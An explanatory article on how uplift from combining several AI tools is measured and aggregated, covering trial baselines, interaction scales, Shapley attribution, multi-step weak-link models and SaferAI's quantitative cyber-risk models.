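# How assistance from several AI tools combines to produce uplift

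## What uplift is and which tools people combine

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with AI help than without it. AI safety researchers use the word mostly about misuse, such as whether a language model would bring someone with little training closer to making a biological weapon or carrying out a large cyberattack than a search engine and a library could. Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's concern that, without new safeguards, its models would soon be capable of "novice uplift", meaning that people with limited scientific knowledge could use them to create dangerous weapons.

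Researchers measure uplift much as they would test a drug. They give a treatment group access to the AI and a control group no access, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Nobody can run such a trial on a real attack, so volunteers instead answer hard exam questions, do harmless laboratory work, or write plans that experts grade. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend also testing a standalone model, meaning an AI model that answers without a person's help. Without that comparison, a reader cannot tell whether the volunteers did anything beyond passing on the model's answer.

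*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) points out that most trials give the treatment group a single model. Outside a trial, people move between a search engine, two or three chat models, an agent and the software used in their field. When someone uses several tools in one harmful project, do the gains add up, multiply, or level off after the first good tool?

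How the gains from combining tools add up matters to developers, because they decide on releases one model at a time. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of each new frontier model before its first external release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* bases the company's weapons thresholds on the uplift that a model provides towards a threat scenario. OpenAI also grades models individually, and rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity, below the top grade of "Critical". If gains level off quickly, testing the best available model measures nearly all of the danger, and releasing a slightly weaker one adds little. But if tools strengthen one another, a developer could correctly measure a small uplift from its own model and still release the capability that someone's project lacked.

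### Compared with what, and for whom

Every uplift figure depends on a baseline, the help that the evaluator assumes a person already has, and developers use different ones. Google compares against a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the risk that would exist if the developer did not deploy the assistant being assessed, so its baseline includes every other tool on the market.

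The size of the uplift depends heavily on the baseline, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a person succeeds at a task 5% of the time with a search engine, 17% with the chat models already on sale, and 19% when a new model is added. Compared with a 2021 baseline of the search engine alone, the combined uplift, meaning the uplift from a set of tools used together, is 14 percentage points. The new model adds 2 points to what today's tools provide. Both figures are correct, and a press release could include either. The 2-point figure is close to what policy writers call marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools already create. Google considers marginal risk when deciding whether a release is acceptable.

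Uplift depends as much on the person as on the baseline. Novice uplift is the gain to someone with little relevant training; expert uplift is the gain to someone who already has the skill. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Clymer and colleagues define one as an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Anthropic has one threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and another for well-funded teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) sets both a minimum and a maximum level of training. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Volunteers for the biology part of its trial needed at least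 one college course in a life science and could not have finished a degree in one. A biology graduate therefore fits Anthropic's lower threshold but is too qualified for that trial, so the trial's results do not transfer directly to Anthropic's policy.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to biology questions and coding tasks. Clymer and colleagues treat success as a curve showing the chance of succeeding after a given amount of time, so a tool can matter just by speeding up the work. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a small study of people reproducing the computations in published papers with an AI agent's help, measured time saved and recovery from blockers. It covered 20 papers and had five participants, all of them co-authors, so it is more useful as an illustration of the measure than as an estimate of the effect's size.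 *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for recording errors and progress at several points along a procedure instead of a single pass or fail. This kind of record is more useful for studying combinations of tools, because a single "failed" result doesn't show which step went wrong or which further tool might have helped.

Gupta and colleagues distinguish generative uplift, in which a model helps someone create a plan from nothing, from revisionist uplift, in which it helps improve an existing plan. This distinction bears on the order in which people use tools. To measure revisionist uplift, the researchers had one group plan with a search engine on the first day and revise with the model on the second. However, no group revised without the model, so the extra day could account for some of any improvement.

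*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers the term "treatment effect" because "uplift" implies an improvement, when AI access may also have no effect or a negative one. The objection has some force for combinations, since a second tool can distract or mislead. Most company policies still use "uplift", and a measured uplift can be zero or negative.

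### The tools and how they meet

The kinds of help below are roles more than products, since one subscription may now cover several of them. As a harmless example, someone with no engineering training wants to build a footbridge over a stream.

A search engine finds sources, such as timber tables, the local building rules and forum posts by people who have tried. A chat model explains the tables, drafts a design and answers follow-up questions. A research agent takes a broader question, works through many pages without supervision and returns a summary with references. An acting agent carries out steps such as running code, filling in the permit application and ordering the wood. A tutor builds the person's own skill, so some of the gain remains after the session ends. A structural-analysis program calculates whether a beam of a given size will hold, which a language model cannot reliably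 do in prose. In biology, programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence play a similar role.

These roles overlap, which makes trials harder to run. Zhang and colleagues had to tell their control group, which was meant to work without AI, to avoid the AI summaries that Google now places above its search results. In the treatment group, 93.5% of participants used the models for research and 76.6% asked them for explanations, so the same models served as both search engine and teacher. These figures don't show how much participants learned. The researchers asked them afterwards when they felt they were just finding answers and when they were learning the underlying biology. The difference matters because someone who has only collected answers needs the tool again for the next problem. OpenAI evidently regards teaching as a separate risk, since it includes "skill-building" in its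 definition of biological and chemical capability.

Within a project, tools can combine in three ways. First, they can work on different steps. The search engine finds the building rules, the structural program checks the beam, and the agent places the order. Each tool improves its own step, but the bridge still fails if a step that no tool helped with goes wrong.

Tools can also work on the same step, as when the builder shows one joint design to two chat models. The second model helps only where the first was wrong or incomplete, and only if the builder can tell which to believe. If both models make the same mistakes, using both helps little more than using one.

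One tool can also operate another. An agent opens the structural program, enters the design, reads off the stresses, thickens the beam and tries again. The builder, who would once have needed a trained operator, now needs only to make a clear request and may never learn to use the program. Developers have begun to cover this case in their policies. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for biology includes a model that would complete the entire engineering process without human intervention if someone connected it to tools and equipment. Google tries to test its models with the software and extra computing power that users are likely to add. A test of "one model" may therefore already be a test of a small combination, and its result depends on which additions the testers thought of.

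### One result, several numbers

Zhang and colleagues, who work mainly at the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gave novices access to several models at once. In the abstract, they write that novices with the models were 4.16 times "more accurate" than controls. Later in the paper, they report that adjusted accuracy rose from approximately 5% to over 17%, which is less than a 4.16-fold increase. The two results differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval makes clear, while "times more accurate" suggests a ratio of accuracies.

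Three measures are in common use:

- The gain in percentage points is one success rate minus the other. From 5% to 17% is 12 points.
- The risk ratio is one success rate divided by the other. Seventeen divided by five is 3.4.
- The odds ratio compares odds, where the odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

The control group's 5% chance of success means odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219. Dividing those odds by one plus themselves (0.219 ÷ 1.219) converts them back into a chance of 18%, for a risk ratio of 3.6. This differs slightly from the 3.4 above because the published percentages are rounded. For instance, a control rate of 4.7% rounds to 5% and leads to 17.0%, which again gives a ratio of 3.6. The models therefore multiplied the novices' success rate by about three and a half.

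The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87. If the control rate is held at exactly 5%, that corresponds to an assisted accuracy between 12% and 27%, so most answers would still be wrong even at the top of the range.

None of this makes 4.16 an error. Odds ratios are the standard output of logistic regression, the usual statistical model for outcomes that either happen or do not. But an odds ratio corresponds to very different changes depending on where people start:

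| Success without help | Success with help, at an odds ratio of 4.16 | Gain in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 18.0% | 13.0 | 3.6 |
| 20% | 51.0% | 31.0 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 80.6% | 30.6 | 1.6 |

When success is rare, the odds ratio and the risk ratio are nearly equal, which is probably why people often treat them as the same thing. They differ widely when the starting success rate is 50%. The points column is the one to use for estimating how many out of a thousand attempts would succeed.

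Even without odds, the choice of measure can change how gains compare. *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark of jobs from the labour market, reports that three AI agents' success rates rose by 11 to 14 percentage points when human experts gave them feedback and let them try again. Relative to each agent's starting rate, the same gains range from 29% to 71%. Nearly all of that spread comes from differences in the starting rates. The agent with the 71% gain must have started at about 20% or below, and the one with the 29% gain at about 40% or above.

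Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring harmful uplift mainly by the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it. This ratio is easy to understand and works for any kind of score, but it becomes infinite when nobody in the control group succeeds. They suggest treating an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has made a previously impossible task possible. With small groups, this would raise many false alarms. If the true unaided success rate is 5%, ten volunteers working without AI will all fail about 60% of the time, and an infinite ratio would then mostly reflect the small size of the group.

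The ratio also has a ceiling, since no success rate can exceed 100%. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold gain as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. If the control group already succeeds a quarter of the time, the gain can be at most fourfold, however good the next tool is. As evaluators include more of today's AI in the baseline, control groups do better, and a fixed threshold becomes harder to reach and eventually impossible.

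## What it means for gains to add, multiply or level off

To find out whether two tools strengthen each other, an evaluator needs four success rates on the same task: with neither tool, with tool A alone, with tool B alone, and with both. A trial with one group for each condition is called a factorial trial. The evaluator uses the first three rates to predict the fourth, assuming that neither tool changes how well the other works. The gap between the predicted and actual rates is the interaction. However, there are several sensible ways to make the prediction, and they give different answers.

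Take an invented task at which people succeed with probability 0.10 when they have neither tool, 0.20 with A and 0.30 with B.

### Five predictions from the same three numbers

The simplest method is to add the gains. A alone raises the success rate by 0.10 and B alone by 0.20, so together they should raise it from 0.10 to 0.40.

Multiplying uses risk ratios instead. A doubles the chance of success and B triples it, so together they should raise it sixfold, to 0.60.

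The log-odds method also multiplies, but it uses odds. The odds of success are 0.111 with neither tool, 0.25 with A and 0.429 with B, so A multiplies the odds by 2.25 and B by 3.86. Applying both multipliers to the starting odds gives 0.964, or a chance of about 0.49. The method is called log-odds because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, as logistic regression does.

Another method calculates how many people would still fail with both tools. Out of 100 people with neither tool, 90 fail. A alone would let 10 of them succeed, or one in nine, and B alone would let 20 succeed, or two in nine. If B helps the same share of those who would otherwise fail, whether or not they have A, then 90 × 8/9 × 7/9, or about 62 people, still fail with both tools, and the success rate is about 0.38. Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence. *Analysis of drug combinations* (Foucquier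 and Guedj, 2015) describes it as one of the most popular ways to judge whether two drugs work better together.

Finally, the gain may come only from the better tool. If B already provides everything A provides, the rate with both is 0.30. Foucquier and Guedj point out that a combination that outperforms its better member is worth having, but that outperforming it is very limited evidence of synergy.

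| Rule | Calculation | Predicted success with both |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplicative | A × B ÷ neither | 0.60 |
| Log-odds | The same, using odds, then converted back to a chance | 0.49 |
| Additive | A + B − neither | 0.40 |
| Shared failures | Multiply and divide the failure rates in the same way, then subtract from 1 | 0.38 |
| Better tool only | The larger of A and B | 0.30 |

Now suppose that people with both tools succeed at a rate of 0.45, which is higher than adding the gains predicts but lower than multiplying them predicts. One analyst could report a positive interaction of 5 percentage points, while another could run a logistic regression on the same data and report a negative interaction. Both would be correct, because the first measures the interaction in percentage points and the second in log-odds. The claim that tools are "more than the sum of their parts" is therefore unclear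 unless the writer names the scale.

Real data can also show a combined effect that is more than additive but less than multiplicative. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer figures from a study of smoking and asbestos. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The combined risk was three times the roughly 1.5% predicted by adding the two effects, but lower than the roughly 5.8% predicted by multiplying them.

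The multiplicative prediction exceeds the additive one by A's gain times B's gain, divided by the unaided success rate. In the example, that is 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ 0.10, or 0.20. The gap is zero only if one of the tools has no effect by itself. So if both tools work, the result cannot match both predictions, and there must be an interaction on at least one scale. VanderWeele and Knol therefore consider it fairly uninteresting to say only that two factors interact. For given gains, the gap widens as unaided success becomes rarer, so the choice of scale matters most for tasks that almost nobody can do alone.

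### Choosing a scale

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative measures of interaction, and argue strongly that the additive one should always be included. If a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in one group of patients and from 4% to 10% in another, the risk ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the multiplicative scale. Yet 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. For the same reason, estimating how many more attacks would succeed requires percentage points.

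Researchers often report the log-odds interaction instead of the additive one, mostly because standard software for logistic regression prints it automatically, while the additive one takes extra work. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which 61% assessed some interaction and only one gave an additive measure. Uplift research could easily do the same, since Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 was an odds ratio.

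In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan use simulated data on 10,000 employees to show how much the choice of scale can matter. A mentoring programme cuts resignations from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote staff and from 46.0% to 32.1% among staff on site. The reduction is much larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but much larger for remote staff as a share of the original risk (76% against 30%), and also larger for them on the log-odds scale. They argue that the right scale depends on the decision. A company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should mentor the staff on site.

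Multiplication is the natural scale when two tools improve different steps of a project and every step must succeed. *Annual Research Review*, an article on developmental disorders, defends the multiplicative model on similar grounds, because in its theory early risk factors act at one stage and later ones at the next. But a multiplicative result, such as a success rate of exactly 0.60 in the example, would not prove that A and B had helped with separate steps. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide to reporting such research, similarly warns that neither the additive nor the multiplicative model points to a particular biological mechanism.

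These predictions are hard to tell apart in small trials, whatever the scale. With 100 volunteers in each of the four groups, the 5-point additive interaction in the example would have a 95% confidence interval from roughly −11 to +21 points. The interval around that estimate would exclude zero only with nearly 1,100 people per group.

### Complements, substitutes and ceilings

Two tools are complements if each is worth more when the other is present, and substitutes if each is worth less. In the example, B adds 20 percentage points for people with no other tool and 25 for people who already have A. A adds 10 points alone and 15 alongside B. Each tool adds 5 more points when the other is present, so they are complements when measured in percentage points. They are substitutes when measured as ratios, because B triples the success rate of people with neither tool but multiplies the success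 rate of people with A by only 2.25. Percentage points are usually the better measure of a tool's worth to someone who wants to succeed once.

Saturation, the point at which a further tool adds little or nothing, is the extreme case of substitution. Whether gains have saturated also depends on the scale used to measure them. *A curative combination cancer therapy achieves high fractional cell killing* gives the example of two drugs that each kill 99% of cancer cells. If the cells that survive one drug are no more likely than others to survive the second, the pair kills 99.99%. The second drug adds less than one percentage point but cuts the number of surviving cells a hundredfold, without any synergy. That reduction matters to a doctor, but for a person attempting one task, raising the chance of success from 99% to 99.99% makes almost no difference.

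Gains can also seem to level off because risk ratios have a ceiling. Suppose the rates were 0.40 with neither tool, 0.60 with A and 0.70 with B. Adding the gains predicts a rate of 0.90 with both tools, while multiplying the risk ratios predicts 1.05, which is impossible. Any actual result would fall below the multiplicative prediction, however well the tools worked together.

A test can also create a ceiling. Wang and Li (2025), in *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression*, define ceiling and floor effects as what happens when a scale is so easy or so hard that many people get the top or bottom score. They cite a finding that at least half of the memory tests of one common type have ceiling effects. If people average 6 on a ten-question exam with no tools, 9 with either tool and 10 with both, the second tool appears to add one mark where the first added three.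 The second tool may add little, or the exam may be too easy to show a larger gain. Only a harder exam could show which is true.

A minimum threshold can make tools look like complements even when their gains only add. Suppose everyone scores 40 unaided, each tool adds 10 marks, and the pass mark is 60. Nobody passes with one tool, and everybody passes with two. This apparent complementarity is an artefact if an examiner picked the pass mark for convenience. But if 60 is the strength at which a footbridge holds, the builder does need both tools.

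A gain above the sum is also not always due to cooperation between the tools. Foucquier and Guedj describe a drug that has an effect of 25% at one dose and 91% at double the dose. Someone who mistook two bottles of it for different drugs and gave one dose from each would expect a combined effect of 50% by adding, or about 44% by the shared-failures rule. The 91% result would look like strong synergy, even though only one drug was involved. For AI tools, the closest equivalent of a dose is time or the number of questions asked. If volunteers with a second chat model also get a second afternoon, they should be compared with people who spent both afternoons on the first model.

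Pharmacologists use Loewe additivity to work out how much of either drug alone would produce the same effect as a mixture of the two. According to *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a paper on antibiotics, Loewe additivity was designed for drugs with the same target and Bliss independence for drugs with different ones. By analogy, an evaluator might compare using two similar chat models with heavier use of one, and reserve Bliss independence for tools that help in unrelated ways.

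### Tools that look useless alone

Someone who cannot read Finnish gets no help from a Finnish manual alone or a translator alone, but can use the two together. Foucquier and Guedj give the pharmacological terms for such combined effects, which are "coalism" when neither drug works alone and "potentiation" when only one does.

Suppose success stays at 0.10 with A alone, rises to 0.30 with B alone and reaches 0.50 with both. A test of A alone would record zero uplift, even though A adds 20 percentage points for anyone who already has B. All five rules predict 0.30 for the two together, because A has no effect of its own to add or multiply. The actual result is higher, so A and B are complements on every scale. VanderWeele and Knol call this a pure interaction, and mention genetic variants that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in people who smoke.

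Interactions that reverse direction are just as robust. If B helps people who have no other tool but confuses people who already have A, no change of scale that preserves the order of the results can remove that reversal. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) traces this point to a 1978 article by the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus, who showed that interactions without such a crossover can disappear when the scale changes.

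If a trial assigns tools at random and no tool ever makes anyone worse off, a positive additive interaction means that some people would succeed with both tools but fail with either one alone. The share of such people is at least the size of the interaction. In the original example, where the rate with both tools was 0.45, at least 5% of people would need both to succeed.

The assumption that tools never hurt is strong, since a chat model can mislead. VanderWeele and Knol give a stricter test that doesn't need this assumption. The success rate with both tools must exceed the sum of the rates with A alone and B alone, with nothing subtracted for the people who succeed unaided. In the example that sum is 0.50, so 0.45 falls short. This means only that the averages cannot prove that somebody needs both tools, not that nobody does.

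### Dividing the credit

The two tools in the original example together raise the success rate by 0.35, from 0.10 to 0.45. How much of that gain is due to A depends on which tool is added first. If A is added first, it adds 0.10 and B then adds 0.25. If B is added first, it adds 0.20 and A then adds 0.15.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over every possible order. A's share is the average of 0.10 and 0.15, or 0.125, and B's is the average of 0.25 and 0.20, or 0.225. Together they make exactly 0.35. With two tools, this amounts to giving each its solo gain plus half the additive interaction. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Shapley (1953), in *A Value for n-Person Games*, had shown that it is the only rule that meets four conditions:

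- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Players who contribute equally get equal shares.
- A player who never contributes anything gets nothing.
- The shares from two separate games add up when someone combines the games.

A simpler method would be to ask what people would lose without each tool. Without A they would lose 0.15, and without B they would lose 0.25. These losses total 0.40, which is more than the gain from using the tools together. Epidemiologists know this problem well. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the shares of a disease attributed to separate causes can total more than 100%.

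With substitutes, the error is an undercount instead. Suppose either of two chat models raises success from 0.10 to 0.40, and having both makes no further difference. A developer that measures marginal risk against everything else on the market, as Clymer and colleagues' baseline does, would correctly find that its model adds zero, because the other model alone already raises success to 0.40. The other developer would find the same, so the two assessments together would account for none of the 30-point rise. Shapley's method credits each model with half of the rise, or 0.15. Ferey and Dehez, in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, apply the method to the legal version of this problem, in which several people's acts would each have been enough to cause the harm.

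Suppose instead that each model is useless alone but the pair raises success from 0.10 to 0.40. Shapley's method again gives each model 0.15, the same as when either model alone produces the full rise. Yet withdrawing one of two complements would prevent the whole rise, while withdrawing one of two substitutes would prevent none of it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know which case applies, and can tell from the four success rates (with neither model, with each alone and with both) but not from the Shapley values.

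The division also depends on who counts as a player. So far it has taken the person using the tools as given. If the person is a third player, without whom nothing succeeds, there are six possible orders of arrival and the whole 0.45 to divide. The person gets about 0.27, B about 0.12 and A about 0.07. A's share falls by nearly half, although what A does has not changed.

Tort law, the law of compensation for harm, has dealt with shared causes for much longer. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, connect Shapley's idea to American legal guidance that apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility. They argue that a weighted Shapley value, in which some players count for more than others, corresponds to the two steps combined. They also give special treatment to harms that happen in sequence, such as a surgeon's error that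 worsens an injury from an earlier accident. The surgeon's error could not have come first, so a plain average over both orders would include an impossible one. The same problem arises when someone learns a subject from a tutor and only later hands the work to an agent.

Ferey and Dehez look at harm after it has occurred, and focus more on dividing it fairly than on the incentives the division creates. Their method is better suited to sharing out damages than to deciding in advance whether a release is safe. No success rate can supply the weights, so a court would have to set them by judging such things as whether a developer could have foreseen the misuse, what precautions it took, and how much blame belongs to the person who chose to do harm.

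## Projects made of steps that must all succeed

The invented tasks so far had a single outcome. Most harmful projects, like the footbridge, have many steps, and someone who fails at just one of them may achieve nothing.

Under the product rule, the chance of finishing such a project is the chance of passing the first step, multiplied by the chance of passing each later step for someone who has passed all the steps before it.

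Suppose a project has five steps, and people have a 50% chance of passing each one, regardless of how they did on earlier steps. About 3% of them finish the project (0.5⁵). If three tools each raise the chance of passing a different step to 90%, about 18% finish (0.9³ × 0.5²), which is 5.8 times as many.

The first tool raises the project's chance of success from 3.1% to 5.6%, the second to 10.1% and the third to 18.2%. Each tool multiplies the chance by 1.8, but the gains grow from 2.5 to 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Tools for separate steps are therefore complements when gains are measured in percentage points, but they don't interact when gains are measured as ratios. An evaluator who tested any one of the three alone would record a gain of 2.5 points.

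If one of the two unhelped steps is much harder, with a 0.05 chance of success, the same three tools raise the total from 0.3% to 1.8%. The risk ratio is still 5.8, because the hard step affects both totals equally, but the gain shrinks to 1.5 percentage points. Even if better tools made the other four steps certain, the total would reach only 5%. The hard step is a bottleneck, as laboratory skill may be in biology, and it can't be detected from the risk ratio alone.

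A further tool can also help most at the bottleneck. Making a 0.5 step certain doubles the project's overall chance of success, while raising the bottleneck from 0.05 to 0.5 multiplies it by ten, which is more than the other three tools achieve together.

### Retries and shared skill

So far, each person has had one try at each step. If everyone gets a second try at each step, and it is as likely to work as the first, the chance of passing a step rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and 24% of people finish all five, compared with 18% using the three tools. Running the whole project twice gives only 6%. Most of the benefit therefore depends on noticing a failure when it happens, and a tool that only detects mistakes could help more than one that prevents some of them.

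Retries can get a project past a bottleneck when failure is due to chance. If each try at a step has an independent 5% chance of success, ten tries will succeed at least once about 40% of the time. But if the 5% means that one person in twenty knows how to do the step and the rest do not, a randomly chosen person's chance is still 5% with ten tries, because retrying does not supply the missing skill. Retries also take time and use up materials, and a failed try at an attack may alert the target.

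People who pass one step are often more likely than others to pass the next, because they are more skilled. Suppose a project has five steps, and half of the group are skilled and pass each step with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.1. The average at each step is 0.5, and multiplying those averages suggests that about 3% of the group will finish, but 29.5% do. The product rule still works if the analyst uses each step's pass rate among people who passed all the earlier steps. For example, nine in ten of those who pass the first step are skilled, so 82% of them pass the second.

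Shared skill can change the uplift even more than it changes the baseline. Suppose three tools again raise everyone's chance of success to 0.9 on three of the steps. The skilled people already had that chance, and the unskilled still face two steps at 0.1, so the share who finish rises only from 29.5% to 29.9%. The average success rate on each step improves exactly as it did before, when the gain was 5.8-fold. Two more tools, for the remaining two steps, would raise the share who finish to 59%. An evaluator who stopped after three tools would wrongly think that the gains had levelled off.

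Using AI can also make success at different steps correlated. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that an AI that is useful for one part of a cyberattack is probably useful for others too. Most current risk models still treat their quantities as independent, an assumption the paper calls "rarely justified".

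### Weak links in economics and biosecurity

*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) applies this arithmetic to production. The theory is named after the rubber seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components. In the model, a product passes through a number of tasks, and each worker's quality is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task. A quality of 0.95 can mean a 5% chance of ruining the product or a guaranteed loss of 5% of its value. Output depends on all the workers' qualities multiplied together.

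Small differences in skill then become large differences in output. Leaving capital aside, on a project with 20 tasks, workers who each achieve 0.99 produce 2.3 times as much as workers who each achieve 0.95. Kremer used this to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others. The model also implies that a good worker is worth most to a firm whose other workers are good, so firms end up hiring people of similar skill.

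The same should hold for tools. If a tool raises a person's chance of success on one of five steps from 0.5 to 0.9, their chance of completing the whole project rises by 2.5 percentage points when they have a 0.5 chance on each of the other four steps, and by 26 points when they have a 0.9 chance on each. This is a reason to expect large uplift for experts who have one real gap, though experts usually have fewer gaps for a tool to fill.

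Kremer assumed that a firm cannot replace one excellent worker with two mediocre ones, which rules out much of the benefit of retries and second opinions. A variant of the model relaxes this assumption a little by letting workers spot a defect before the next stage begins. A late mistake wastes more work than an early one, so the best workers belong at the end, although the order of the steps does not change the chance of completing them all in one attempt. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he painted the face and hands.

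In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of steps to compare the biosecurity risk from the many people with few resources with the risk from the small number who are well resourced. They assumed that the steps are independent, that the chance of passing each one rises along an S-shaped curve with the person's or group's power, and that power is very unequally distributed. Under these assumptions, whoever caused an attack or accident would probably be powerful, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. If there are fewer steps, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely cause. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits who succeeds.

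The length of the chain greatly affects the chance of success. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 10% chance of passing each step, and ten experts each have a 90% chance. With five steps, the amateurs would average 0.1 successes in total and the experts 5.9. With three steps, the averages would be 10 and 7.3. A tool that takes over a step completely therefore makes amateurs ten times as likely to succeed, but experts only 1.1 times as likely.

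In a reply, Montague (2023) says that Sandberg and Nelson argued that amateurs as a group pose most of the danger. Sandberg and Nelson's abstract supports that only for short chains of steps. Montague also notes that they acknowledge that a single step much harder than the rest might overturn their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat.

### SaferAI's cyber risk models

SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, used chains of this kind in December 2025 to estimate how much AI adds to the damage from cyberattacks. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's account of the work, takes as its example a 1975 study that first applied probabilities systematically to nuclear reactor safety. Critics attacked the study's numbers, but it identified seemingly minor events as the main contributors to accident risk, and the Three Mile Island accident began with such events four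 years later.

SaferAI built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and type of attack. They range from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states, with ransomware, extortion over stolen data and sabotage of power companies in between. The expected damage per year in each model is:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

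SaferAI's starting figures for ransomware gangs that attack small firms without using AI are 10 gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives about $102 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would be about five times as large.

The chance of success is itself a product. SaferAI divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers try to achieve and how, and kept only those steps whose failure would defeat the whole attack. Some steps involve more than one method, and the models combine these with AND, OR and CHOICE nodes. For two methods that work 50% and 40% of the time, independently of each other, the results are:

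- AND, where the attacker needs both methods to work: 20%.
- OR, where the attacker can try both and needs only one to work: 70%.
- CHOICE, where one is enough but the attacker can try only one: 50%, if the attacker picks the better method.

Hardly anyone has measured how AI changes these quantities, so SaferAI asked experts. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to join a two-round Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Typically, they estimated how likely a given attacker would be to pass a given step with help from an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. SaferAI then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges to calculate a range for the total damage.

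The models use two benchmarks to represent the AI's ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that reward people for reporting them. SaferAI linked each estimated quantity to one benchmark and compared three levels: no AI, the best agents of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that has mastered both benchmarks. An earlier paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried the method on a single step with a baseline success rate of 25% and estimated that the AI of the time gave an uplift of 5–10%.

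The human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. Even that required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, eight weeks and $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists.

### Results for the nine scenarios

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest relative increase was for amateurs sending fraudulent emails. Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts explained the decreases by saying that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down.

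SaferAI also suspects a statistical cause. Some baseline ranges were wide and lopsided, and the simulated experts replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. That lowers the average even when nobody expects a real change, so the two decreases may partly be artefacts of the method.

For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts put the most likely value for the overall chance of success at 1.6% with late-2025 AI and 4.4% with an AI that had mastered both benchmarks. Most of this change came from the low end of the range, where the 5th percentile tripled from 0.4% to 1.3%, while the 95th percentile rose only from 15% to 18%. With late-2025 AI, the 5th-to-95th percentile range for annual damage was about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

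Human experts expected much more uplift in this scenario than the simulated estimates did, in some comparisons more than ten times as much. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by only 6% on average, but the simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These gaps become very large when the factors are multiplied, since halving three factors cuts the total to an eighth.

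SaferAI used Shapley values to divide each increase in damage among the factors behind it, but applied them to the logarithm of the damage. On that scale the factors' effects add, so their shares don't depend on the order in which they are counted. If AI doubles the number of attackers and triples their chance of success, damage rises sixfold, and the shares are 39% and 61% in either order. No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. Attempts per attacker never made the largest contribution, and a factor that was crucial in one scenario was often negligible, or even negative, in another.

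SaferAI also used logarithms to locate the bottlenecks. In the five-step example with one hard step, the 0.05 step accounts for 52% of the logarithm of the total chance before the three tools are added and 75% afterwards. In the human experts' estimates for attacks on small firms, the bottleneck changed as AI improved. Gaining higher access rights was harder than moving between machines without AI, but easier with the AI of late 2025. The most useful tool for an attacker to add therefore depends on which steps the existing tools have already made easier.

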